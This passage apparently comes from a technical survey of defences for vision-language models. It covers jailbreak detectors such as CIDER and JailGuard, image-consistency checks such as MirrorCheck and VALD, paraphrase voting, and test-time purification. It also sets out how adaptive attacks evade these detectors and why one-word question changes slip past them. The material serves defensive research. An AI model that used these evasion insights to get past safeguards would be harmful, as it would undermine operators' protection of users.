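Denoising removes part of what the attacker added, so an altered image becomes less similar to the request, while a clean image's similarity changes less. As an invented example, suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.010 and an altered image starts with a similarity of 0.220. After 50 iterations the similarity is 0.214, a fall of 0.006, so the image passes that check. After 100 it is 0.207, a fall of 0.013, so CIDER flags the image.

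If any check fails, the model refuses to answer. Otherwise, it receives the original picture and answers as usual. Passing on the denoised picture every time could not replace the checks, because denoised versions of the altered images still made the model comply with many of the requests.

Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ by pairing harmful requests with clean photographs and choosing the value at which 95% of the photographs pass. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore 5%, at least for similar inputs.

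Their main test had 800 pairs, made from 160 harmful requests and a few altered images, and CIDER flagged 79.69% of them. For comparison they ran JailGuard, a detector that makes several modified copies of an input and flags it if the model's answers to the copies differ too much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, had reported an accuracy of 82.90% on image inputs, based on the idea that small changes break an attack more easily than they disturb an ordinary question. In the test by Xu and colleagues, JailGuard's detection rate depended heavily on the model it protected:

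| Detector | Protected model | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Any | 79.69% |
| JailGuard | InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.5 | 39.50% |
| JailGuard | MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% |
| JailGuard | Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
| JailGuard | GPT-4V | 94.00% |

CIDER has the same detection rate for every model because it doesn't use the model's answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the variation in JailGuard's rate to how reliably each model refuses harmful requests. The comparison is incomplete because the table has no false-alarm rates for JailGuard, and any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs, including harmless ones.

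The exact size of the test is slightly uncertain. No whole number out of 800 gives 79.69%, but 510 out of 640 does, which would fit 160 requests with four images each. Either way, the test probably contained only four or five different altered images, too few to show how much the detection rate varies between them. When Xu and colleagues used images from a different attack of the same type, CIDER flagged 93.87%.

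The attacks that CIDER missed seem to have been weak. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 60% of the attacks. CIDER missed about a fifth of the pairs, so about 12% of the attacks should still have worked if the missed ones were typical, but none did. CIDER also added only about one second per input, while JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as the unprotected model.

Xu and colleagues designed CIDER to detect attacks that alter an image's pixels, and they say its effect on other attacks is uncertain. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that CIDER caught 1.0% of attacks that used pictures of rendered text, at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, although these scores predate a correction to the test.

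### The cost on ordinary questions

On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, adding CIDER lowered the models' scores by about 30%. Scores for recognition, general knowledge and the quality of written answers fell most, while those for reading text, spatial questions and mathematics hardly changed. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to CIDER's refusal to answer whenever it flags an image. A variant that passed the denoised image to the model instead of refusing had almost no effect on the scores but was a much weaker defence.

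A false-alarm rate of 5% can't easily explain a loss of 30%. If a refusal scores zero and the other answers stay the same, CIDER must have refused about 30% of these questions, unless it mainly refused the ones the models would have answered well.

The calibration data may be the reason. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ with harmful requests and unrelated photographs, so there was little similarity for denoising to remove. Ordinary questions are about something in the picture. If someone asks about the pattern on a distant tie and the denoiser smooths the pattern away, the similarity can fall even though nobody has altered the image. This doesn't explain why scores barely changed for questions about text in images, which also depend on fine detail.

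Another possible reason is that the threshold $\tau$ was set for a single check. CIDER gives every image seven chances to fail, but the printed formula for the 95% pass rate contains only one denoised version per sample. If $\tau$ allowed 5% of single checks to fail, up to 35% of clean images could fail at least one of the seven. However, Xu and colleagues describe the 95% as a share of images, so their code may well have handled this correctly.

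The false-alarm rate from calibration may not hold for users' questions. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a related problem, in which detectors that learn only from harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar ones for attacks. A developer who wants to use CIDER should therefore measure false alarms on a sample of real conversations.

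### When attacks are rare

Even a true false-alarm rate of 5% causes trouble if few images are altered. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 images and that attackers have altered 10 of them. With a detection rate of 79.69%, CIDER catches about 8. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 clean images, or about 500:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean images | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |

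Only 8 of the 508 flagged images are altered, or 1.6%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of all images is altered, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the altered images and a share $a$ of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged image is altered is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)a}.$$

This number is called precision, and a better detection rate hardly changes it when so few images are altered. A detector that caught all 10 altered images would still raise 500 false alarms, and its precision would be 2.0%. To reach 50% while catching 8, the detector could flag only 8 of the 9,990 clean images, a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. If the true false-alarm rate is closer to the 30% suggested by the MM-Vet scores, the service would refuse about 3,000 ordinary users while stopping 8 attacks.

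How much a 5% false-alarm rate matters depends on what the system does after a flag. If it refuses to answer, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. If it runs a second, slower check, a false alarm only adds some computing time, and 5% may be acceptable.

### Drawing a new picture from the description

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that runs after the model has produced some text. The idea is that an altered image makes the model describe something that isn't in the picture, so an image generated from that description should look different from the input image. A 2026 revision added a randomised version of the method.

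The check has three steps. The model $F$ first describes the input image $x$, and a text-to-image model $G$ draws a new image from that description:

$$t = F(x), \qquad x' = G(t).$$

An image encoder $E$ then computes an embedding for each picture, and MirrorCheck flags the input if

$$\cos\big(E(x), E(x')\big) < \tau.$$

If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and the model describes it correctly, the new picture will show a different dog and beach, but its embedding should still be similar to the photograph's. If the attacker has made the model describe a red fire hydrant instead, the new picture will show a hydrant, and the similarity should be low.

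Fares and colleagues tested this on four models with a published attack that has two forms. The transfer form adjusts the pixels until a separate encoder gives the image nearly the same embedding as a picture of the attacker's choice. The query form also uses the responses of the model under attack. With one of the image encoders, a version of CLIP called RN50, the average similarities and the detection accuracy were:

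| Attacked model | Clean images | Transfer attack | Query attack | Accuracy, transfer | Accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.720 | 0.414 | 0.421 | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| BLIP | 0.699 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.712 | 0.439 | 0.409 | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Img2Prompt | 0.652 | 0.389 | 0.448 | 84.1% | 80.7% |

The average scores for clean and altered images are far apart, but individual scores overlap. For UniDiffuser, clean images scored between 0.241 and 0.931, and images altered with the transfer attack scored between 0.118 and 0.872. A clean image can score low because the description left something out or the text-to-image model rendered the description badly.

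Accuracy here is the share of all images, clean and altered, that the detector classifies correctly. False-alarm rates were 8.5% for UniDiffuser under the transfer attack and 16.0% for Img2Prompt. In the example with 10 altered images in 10,000, an 8.5% rate would produce about 850 false alarms. Fares and colleagues report that overall performance improves as the share of clean images rises towards 99.9%, but accuracy is not very informative at that share, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

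Whether the check works can also depend on the encoder. When Fares and colleagues used another version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, on UniDiffuser, images from the transfer attack had a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and accuracy fell to 36.6%, worse than guessing. This is probably because the attack had used the same encoder, so its embeddings of the altered image and of the picture drawn from the false description were similar. ViT-B/32 worked well against the same attack on the other three models. Averaging over several encoders reduces the risk of this failure.

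### The randomised version

The version added in 2026 randomly picks a text-to-image model from a small collection and a set of encoders from a larger one. It also adds a little random noise to each encoder's parameters, uses the encoder once, and discards the noise. As a result, an attacker can no longer tune an image to one fixed set of networks.

The next table compares this version with CIDER, JailGuard, and a simple baseline that uses CLIP to compare the image with the model's text directly, without drawing anything. The figures are detection rates as Fares and colleagues report them:

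| Attacked model | MirrorCheck, randomised | CIDER | JailGuard | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| OpenFlamingo | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The direct comparison was almost useless, so drawing the picture clearly helps. Fares and colleagues had expected CLIP to do poorly at such comparisons because it is insensitive to word order and to the relations between objects. Perhaps the attacks had also fooled the CLIP encoder used for the comparison.

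They also conclude that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the alternatives, which holds for the captioning models at the top of the table but not for the three models below them. On MiniGPT-4, it does much worse than CIDER and JailGuard. The lower three models were answering questions, and an answer usually describes less of the picture than a caption does, which may give the text-to-image model too little detail to work from.

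The full procedure takes about 15 seconds per image, 10 for the similarity calculation and 5 for the drawing. With fewer drawing steps, it takes 1.2 seconds but is slightly less accurate.

### Attacks designed to get past MirrorCheck

All the results so far are for attackers who did not know about the detector. An adaptive attacker, who does know about it, has to make the model give a false description and also make the picture drawn from that description resemble the altered image. Fares and colleagues argue that these goals conflict, because a very different description leads to a very different picture.

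To test this, they gave an attacker full knowledge of the model, the text-to-image models and all the encoders. Text consists of separate words, so the attacker can't calculate how a small change in the pixels would affect the drawing. To get around this, they trained a small network that converts the model's internal caption features into the features that the text-to-image model needs, without passing through words. The attacker could then optimise the pixels over the whole chain, averaging over the random choices.

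The randomised version was nearly 95% accurate against this attack with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and above 98% accurate with seven or more encoders at every noise level. With a single encoder and the most noise, it was 71% accurate.

These numbers are uncertain because the attack used only ten image-target pairs. Even if a detector catches all ten altered images, its true detection rate could be as low as about 75%. The adaptive attack was also easier to catch than the ordinary transfer attack on the same model, against which accuracy was between 86% and 94%. An attacker who knows the detector could use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive one should never do worse. Its worse performance suggests that the optimisation worked poorly, making this the kind of weak test that NIST warns about.

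A second adaptive attack was more successful. It tried to make the altered image resemble both a picture of the target caption and the picture that MirrorCheck would draw, and Fares and colleagues varied how many of the defender's encoders the attacker knew:

| Encoders used by the defender | Attacker knows all | With parameter noise | Attacker knows all but one | With parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
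| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than chance if the test had as many clean images as altered ones. Using more encoders raises accuracy, and so does keeping at least one secret from the attacker if the defender has only one or two. Fares and colleagues describe the accuracy as high even when the attacker knows every encoder, but that overstates values between 0.50 and 0.85. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with 20 images, so small differences in the table mean little.

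The model's captions were less similar to the target caption under the adaptive attack (0.60 to 0.67, averaged over encoders) than under the ordinary one (0.73). Some of the images that got past MirrorCheck may therefore not have produced the description the attacker wanted.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) criticises earlier detectors, including MirrorCheck, because their developers often did not test them against the latest attacks or in varied settings.

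### Two newer checks that look mainly at the image

Two methods from 2026 decide mostly or entirely without the user's question. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) starts from the observation that a slight edit to a picture, such as cropping or blurring it, should hardly change its embedding. If an attacker has tuned the pixels precisely, the same edit may disturb the tuning and move the embedding further.

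VALD makes ten changed copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some pixels. It passes the image as clean if the average similarity between the original and the copies is above a threshold, set so that 95% of clean images pass. This first check adds only 0.1 seconds. For the remaining images, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD compares the descriptions the same way JailGuard does. If they disagree too much, a separate language model combines them into one, keeping what most of them have in common.

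In tests with three models and three attacks, VALD detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of altered images and correctly passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. It also repaired the output. After one attack lowered the similarity between LLaVA-1.5's captions and the reference captions from 0.722 to 0.268, VALD raised it to 0.716. The combined description can still be wrong if most of the copies lead to the same mistake. In one case, it described three motorcycles in a picture of two.

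Kadvil and colleagues are unusual in reporting what happens when attacks become less common. With equal numbers of clean and altered images, about 96% of the flagged images were altered. When 95% of the images were clean, that share fell to about 57%. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4%, the share would be about 2% in the example with 10 altered images in 10,000.

False alarms do less harm in VALD than in CIDER, because VALD doesn't refuse to answer. A flagged image takes 22.9 seconds instead of 1.9, so if 4% of clean images are flagged, the average time for clean images rises by less than a second. The threshold still needs attention, because a value set on one collection of photographs led VALD to flag more clean images from another.

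None of these tests used an attacker who knew VALD's full procedure, but one attack, M-Attack, crops the image at random during optimisation so that the altered image still fools the model after cropping. The defence had no effect on M-Attack when it used only crops, and the caption score stayed at about 0.36. With the mixture of changes, the score rose to 0.673. An attacker could presumably optimise against the whole mixture too.

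The other method, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), compares the image with a fixed list of 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. A CLIP-style model computes the similarity between the image and each phrase, and the program summarises these similarities in 43 numbers. Some of the numbers describe how the similarities spread over the seven categories, others how far they differ from the usual pattern for clean images, and others how much they change when the program slightly shifts or blurs the image. A small neural network, trained on clean and altered images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

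Vashagh and Razavi-Far report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. Across three datasets, three encoders and five attacks, the results were between 91.0% and 99.95% when the network was tested on the same attack it was trained on. When it was trained on one attack and tested on the other four, they were still between 90.1% and 99.8%.

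The results were much lower when the attacker optimised against the detector as well. The table shows ROC-AUC in percent for closely related versions of the same encoder, though the two settings may differ in other details:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector known | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (many small steps) | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
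| CW (aims for a small change) | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Flow (moves pixels slightly) | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |
| Mean | 99.5 | 79.3 | 98.6 | 83.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking a clean image above an altered one rises from less than 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5. The response profiles still did better than four older detectors based on embedding distances, whose means ranged from 64.8% to 75.2% under the same conditions. The profiles take about 30 milliseconds per image, far less than generating a new image.

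### Why a natural question gets through

All of these methods look for signs that somebody has altered the image. In the street example, only one word of the question has changed, so the checks have little or nothing to detect:

| Check | What it compares | What changes when "retailers" replaces "stores" |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | The question with the image, before and after denoising | The embedding of the question, slightly |
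| MirrorCheck | The image with a picture drawn from its description | Nothing, if the model describes the image separately |
| VALD, first check | The image with changed copies of itself | Nothing |
| Response profiles | The image with 70 fixed phrases | Nothing |

A check that doesn't receive the question will flag a natural adversarial question as often as it flags the original. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 5% of these attacks, but only because it flags 5% of all inputs.

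CIDER does use the question, but mostly as a way to measure the image. If all embeddings have length 1, the fall in similarity is

$$\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j = \mathbf{t} \cdot (\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{d}_j) \leq \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the question, so if denoising hardly moves the image embedding, no wording can produce a large fall. Replacing $\mathbf{t}$ with the embedding $\mathbf{t}'$ of a reworded question changes the result by at most $\lVert \mathbf{t}' - \mathbf{t} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert$. Both distances are small when the words are near-synonyms and the image is clean. The calculation also doesn't use the model's wrong answer.

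MirrorCheck has a better chance in principle, because it uses text that the model wrote. But a general description of the street would probably be correct and mention the shops, so the new picture would resemble the old one. The program couldn't use the answer instead, because "No" doesn't describe a picture. A developer could first turn the question and answer into a sentence, such as "None of the buildings are retailers", but text-to-image models are often bad at leaving things out when asked. Even in the example where a model called black hair red, changing the hair colour might not change the embedding of the whole picture much.

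Longer answers give this kind of check more content to compare with the image. A picture generated from LLaVA-1.5's caption about a man throwing a frisbee in front of a garage would contain a man, and its similarity to a photograph of an empty garage could well be low enough to be flagged. So MirrorCheck might catch some dialogue hallucinations in captions if the model writes the caption within the same conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this, since the published experiments with MirrorCheck all use altered images.

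A consistency check can also miss an altered image if the image's effect appears only later, as in visual memory injection, because the model's early descriptions are correct and would probably pass.

Most other defences for these models concentrate on the image as well. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists 16 methods that train the model to resist attacks, adapt it while it is in use, or clean the input. Only one mainly targets attacks on both image and text, and the paper includes such attacks among the problems that still need better solutions. Even a perfect detector of altered images would leave the wrong answer about the retailers in place. A defender needs to compare that answer with something else, such as the model's answer to a reworded version of the question.

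## Comparing answers across wordings and views

If a model answers "No" to "Are any of them retailers?", a program can ask the same thing in other words and see whether the answer changes. This check bears directly on changed questions, and it needs neither the correct answer nor the wording that the attacker started from. Given an image $I$, a dialogue history $H$ and $n$ wordings $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ of one question, the program computes the share of answers that match the most common one:

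$$s = \max_a \frac{|\{i : f(I, H, Q_i) = a\}|}{n}.$$

When $s$ is below a chosen threshold, the program can flag the question, return the most common answer, or ask the user to clarify.

### A vote over five wordings

In this invented example, the picture shows a street with shops, so the correct answer is yes. In the first case, the model handles the word "retailers" badly. In the second, the shopfronts are too small for the model to recognize.

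| Wording | Trouble with a word | Trouble with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Are any of them retailers?" | No | No |
| "Are there any retailers among them?" | No | No |
| "Are any of those buildings shops?" | Yes | No |
| "Is at least one of them a store?" | Yes | No |
| "Do any of them sell things to the public?" | Yes | No |

In the first case $s$ is 0.6, and the majority answer is correct. In the second $s$ is 1, so the wrong answer passes with the highest possible score. A false statement earlier in the dialogue could have the same effect, because every wording follows the same history.

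A majority vote across wordings helps less when the model tends to get them wrong together. Suppose the model answers each of five wordings correctly with probability 80%, independently of the others. The majority is then right 94% of the time, and all five answers are wrong only 0.03% of the time. Now suppose the model misreads the picture for 10% of questions and gets every wording of these wrong. It answers each wording of the other questions correctly with probability 8/9, again independently. Each answer is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time, and one in six unanimous answers is wrong.

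Nobody seems to have tried such a vote on the questions that Yu and Rieser attacked. An attacker who knew about the vote could search for a question whose most likely paraphrases also produce wrong answers.

### Cycle consistency

Testing models on several wordings of a question is older than today's assistants. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset with three human-written rephrasings for each of 40,504 questions from VQA v2. Its consensus score, $CS(k)$, is the share of sets of $k$ wordings of a question in which the model answers every wording correctly. A model that gets three of the four wordings right has a $CS(1)$ of 3/4, a $CS(2)$ of 3/6, a $CS(3)$ of 1/4 and a $CS(4)$ of 0.

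MUTAN, one of the models they tested, had a $CS(1)$ of 56.68%. If its answers to different wordings had been independent, it would have got all four wordings right for about 10% of questions. It did so for 32.76%, so its answers tended to be right or wrong together, as in the less favourable calculation above.

Shah and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency through training. A question-answering model answers the original question $Q$ with $A'$. A second model writes a new question $Q'$ from the image and $A'$, and the first model answers that with $A''$. Training minimises

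$$\ell_{\text{answer}}(A', A) + w_1\,\ell_{\text{question}}(Q', Q) + w_2\,\ell_{\text{answer}}(A'', A),$$

where $A$ is the correct answer and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed weights. The three terms penalise a wrong first answer, a new question that strays from the original, and a wrong second answer.

The second model can easily write a question that isn't a paraphrase of the original, because many different questions about a picture have the answer "yes". When Shah and colleagues used all the generated questions, the accuracy of Pythia, a leading model of 2018, fell from 68.58% to 63.77% on the standard test. They then kept only questions that the first model answered correctly or whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original's. Accuracy recovered to 68.88%, and on VQA-Rephrasings the share of questions that Pythia got right in all four wordings rose from 39.49% to 44.30%.

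Training that rewards only agreement can also teach a model to give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Before this training, the model changed its answer to 14.6% of 158 yes-or-no questions when the wording changed. Rewarding both agreement and accuracy avoided the problem and cut these changes by 69.6%.

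### How often newer models change their answers

Rewording still changes many answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the photographs in NaturalBench. The model answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?". It gave the same answer to every rewording for somewhat more than 60% of the questions. That share fell to about half when small changes to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels, also counted.

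The kind of rewording matters. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, collected 92,856 paraphrases of questions about chest X-rays and measured how often each type changed a model's answer:

| Change to the question | Example | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "cardiomegaly" to "enlarged heart" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | Active to passive voice | 10–15% |
| Framing | "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

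Programs such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack therefore search among the mildest kind of change. The last row may overstate the problem, because a radiologist could reasonably see some sign of a disease without concluding that the patient has the disease.

Two general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 19.3% and 22.8% of their answers on the 500 questions that had caused the most changes across all the models. Their rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

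Answers to simple questions about colour are more stable. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested seven rewordings of each question. A rewording led to the same result as the original in 93.9% of cases, averaged over three open models, and all eight wordings agreed in 81.7%. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B was about as stable as these three, but InternVL-26B was less stable, with an average agreement of 80%. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that larger or more accurate models are not necessarily more stable.

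Accuracy scores can hide these changes. According to *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems for reading pathology slides changed between 8% and 23% of their answers after a paraphrase, but their accuracy did not measurably change. Some answers presumably went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

All these measurements cover mostly small or older models, so the leading assistants of late 2026 may well be more stable.

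### The cost of asking again

Five wordings require five answers, plus a call to a language model to write the paraphrases. The total computation can be well below five times that of one answer if the image and history come before the question, because the software can then process them once and reuse the result for each wording. It can't reuse the result across different views of the image.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If ordinary questions were as stable as the colour questions, a program that flagged any disagreement among eight wordings would flag about 18% of ordinary questions. With 10 attacks among 10,000 questions, that would mean roughly 1,800 false alarms. Disagreement is a better sign of a doubtful answer than of an attack, since *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* found that stable answers were far more likely to be correct.

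The paraphrases may be faulty. For PSF-Med, GPT-4 wrote them under instructions to preserve the clinical meaning, and GPT-5-mini checked each one, rejecting 93.3% of those that used negation. "Is there a mass?" and "Is a mass absent?" should have opposite answers, so a program that only compared the two replies would mark correct answers as inconsistent. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% of 500 pairs, so the filter is uncertain in about one case in twelve.

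A faithful paraphrase also preserves the attacker's change. If the question "Is the furnace lit?" is paired with a picture of a fireplace, a good paraphrase will still be about a furnace. The model may then answer "No" to every wording, which could be a fair answer to the question as written.

### Errors that every version shares

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, and a vote among those answers cannot correct the error. On the 500 hardest questions from one of the X-ray collections, GPT-5-mini changed only 8.7% of its answers after rewording, but only 5.6% of its answers were correct. This is far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the cause may be a strong bias towards one answer or a problem with the labels.

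A model can also give consistent answers because it hardly uses the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer to 85.0% of questions. On these questions its answers were more stable than those of the smaller MedGemma-4B, which depended more on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between stability and use of the image. But in their main results on the same X-ray collection, the larger model's answers changed more often than the smaller one's (10.6% of cases versus 6.7%), so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

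Asking the opposite question catches a model that always says yes, but not one that misreads the image the same way each time. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions and found models that gave opposite answers, as they should, but got both wrong.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which errors such comparisons must miss, using questions about charts. Let $e$ be the model's error, so that it reports $e(a)$ when the correct answer is $a$. Most checks change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the colours of the chart, and expect the same reply. An error that doesn't depend on the colours always passes. They therefore change the data, in a way that turns the correct answer $a$ into a known $\varphi(a)$. The check misses the error exactly when

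$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)).$$

Suppose a bar shows 40 and the model reads every value 10 too high. It reports 50, whatever colours the chart uses. If the program doubles the data, the model reads 80 as 90, but twice its first answer is 100, which exposes the error. If the program instead adds 5 to the data, the model reads 45 as 55, exactly 5 more than before, so the check misses the error. Adding 5 does expose errors that multiply every value, which doubling misses. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two edits together catch every error of the form $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$, except when the model reads the chart correctly.

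The choice of edit matters just as much for confused labels. On 150 charts with six categories, swapping two labels exposed an error in 5.3% of cases, while shifting every label by one position exposed it in 44.0%. A program can make these edits because it draws the chart from known data. A street photograph has no such data, so a defender would have to add or remove a shop in the image itself and trust that the edit worked.

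An easier way to expose an error shared by several answers is to change the type of question. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model's caption mentioned a dining table that was not in the picture, but the model answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Comparing long descriptions with short answers can reveal errors that a model would repeat across five similar yes-or-no questions.

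### One changed word and a false explanation

A model's answer can also stay the same while its explanation becomes wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked models that give an answer followed by a short explanation. They used BERT-Attack to replace words in the question and kept only versions whose sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's. They tested a target model built on DistilGPT2, a small language model, with image features from CLIP, on VQA-X and A-OKVQA, two sets of questions with human-written explanations.

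For a picture of people in costume, the original question was "Is this at an event?" and the reference answer was yes. After BERT-Attack changed "event" to "invitational", the model answered no, "because there are no people in the picture". In another case, "Is this room clean?" became "Is this room neat?". The model still answered yes, but its reason was that the room had a toilet and a sink. Comparing only the two answers would have missed the second failure.

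The first example is not clearly an attack, because "no" may be the correct answer to the new question. A gathering of people in costume is an event but not necessarily an invitational. The claim that the picture contains no people is false under either wording, and a program could check it by asking the model whether there are people.

Yeh and colleagues measured their attack's effect by how closely the explanations matched human ones. Compared with making one noun plural, the attack lowered BLEU-2, a score based on shared words and word pairs, by a further 4% on VQA-X, and METEOR, another word-overlap score, by a further 1.9% on A-OKVQA. The differences are modest, and an explanation can lose points for giving the same reason in different words. The scores also don't measure how many explanations contradicted the image.

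As a remedy, they had GPT-4o write a short statement of background knowledge for each question, added it to the input, and trained the model further on the result. Given the statement that events are organised gatherings of people, the model answered yes to the "invitational" question and explained that people were dressed up. Its explanations also matched the human ones more closely overall.

However, the test probably gave the defence information it would not have in use, when a defender receives only the attacked question. The statement explains "event", the word the attacker had removed. Yeh and colleagues say another statement came from the original question about a "dress" and helped with the attacked question about a "gown". GPT-4o could presumably explain "invitational" too, but whether that would help as much is unknown. Yeh and colleagues left larger vision-language models to future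 work.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests explanations by changing the picture instead. The method edits something mentioned in the explanation, asks the same question again, and uses a language model to judge whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. The answer need not always change, because a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise the car without the headlights.

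### Several views of an altered image

Comparing views works best when the attacker has changed the pixels. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, use it to protect CLIP when it classifies images. CLIP compares the embedding of an image with the embedding of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the most similar. An attacker can make it choose "wolf" by changing each pixel value by at most 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC) tries to undo the change before CLIP gives its answer:

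1. The program makes a small first correction to the pixels, which moves the embedding away from where the attack left it.
2. It makes several views of the corrected image and averages the class probabilities that CLIP gives them. It then sharpens the average, which for example turns 60% dog and 40% wolf into 69% and 31%.
3. It combines the class texts' embeddings in these proportions into one target embedding, $\mathbf{t}_{soft}$.
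4. It searches for a better correction $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which brings the image closer to the target and further from the most similar competing class.
5. It mirrors one copy of the corrected image, adds slight noise to the copies, averages CLIP's scores for them, and chooses the class with the highest score.

The fourth step is the semantic part of the method. It maximises

$$\cos\big(E(x + \boldsymbol{\delta}), \mathbf{t}_{soft}\big) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} \cos\big(E(x + \boldsymbol{\delta}), \mathbf{t}_k\big),$$

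together with a term that keeps pushing the embedding away from its starting point. Here $x$ is the attacked image, $E$ is CLIP's image encoder, $\hat{y}$ is the class that looks most likely after the first correction, and $\mathbf{t}_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$. The class in the second term is the "hard negative", such as the wolf in a picture of a dog. The spatial part of the method is the averaging over views.

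Liu and colleagues tested SCC on 22 datasets, 16 general and 6 medical. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the earlier method TTC, which uses only the first kind of correction, for comparison:

| Model and datasets | Images | No defence | TTC | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16 general | Attacked | 2.70 | 39.17 | 51.68 |
| CLIP, 16 general | Clean | 61.51 | 59.75 | 60.21 |
| BioMedCLIP, 6 medical | Attacked | 0.08 | 10.62 | 34.00 |
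| BioMedCLIP, 6 medical | Clean | 44.90 | 39.27 | 44.63 |

Most of the gain over TTC on the general datasets comes from averaging the views. Accuracy on attacked images was 39.76% with only the semantic part, hardly better than TTC, and 48.01% with only the spatial part. SCC takes only slightly longer than TTC, at 0.0125 seconds per image compared with 0.012. When the attacker could change pixel values by up to 4 instead of 1, SCC's accuracy on the general datasets fell to 27.88%.

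The attacker in the main test knew the model's weights and gradients but not the corrections that SCC would apply. These results don't show how well SCC would work against an adaptive attacker, who could optimise the image against the whole procedure. SCC also depends on its first guess. If most views of the image wrongly point to "wolf", the fourth step will push the image further towards that class.

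Liu and colleagues tested only classification from altered images, so SCC's value for dialogue is unknown. The method needs a fixed list of classes, while an assistant can give any answer. It also corrects only pixels, which need no correction in the "retailers" example.

### Answers with and without the dialogue

For dialogue hallucinations, the natural comparison is between an answer given with the history and one given without it. Zhong and colleagues built this comparison into the way the model writes its answer. For each token, the model computes one set of scores with the history, $\mathbf{z}_H$, and one without it, $\mathbf{z}_0$. Their method, residual visual decoding, mixes the two:

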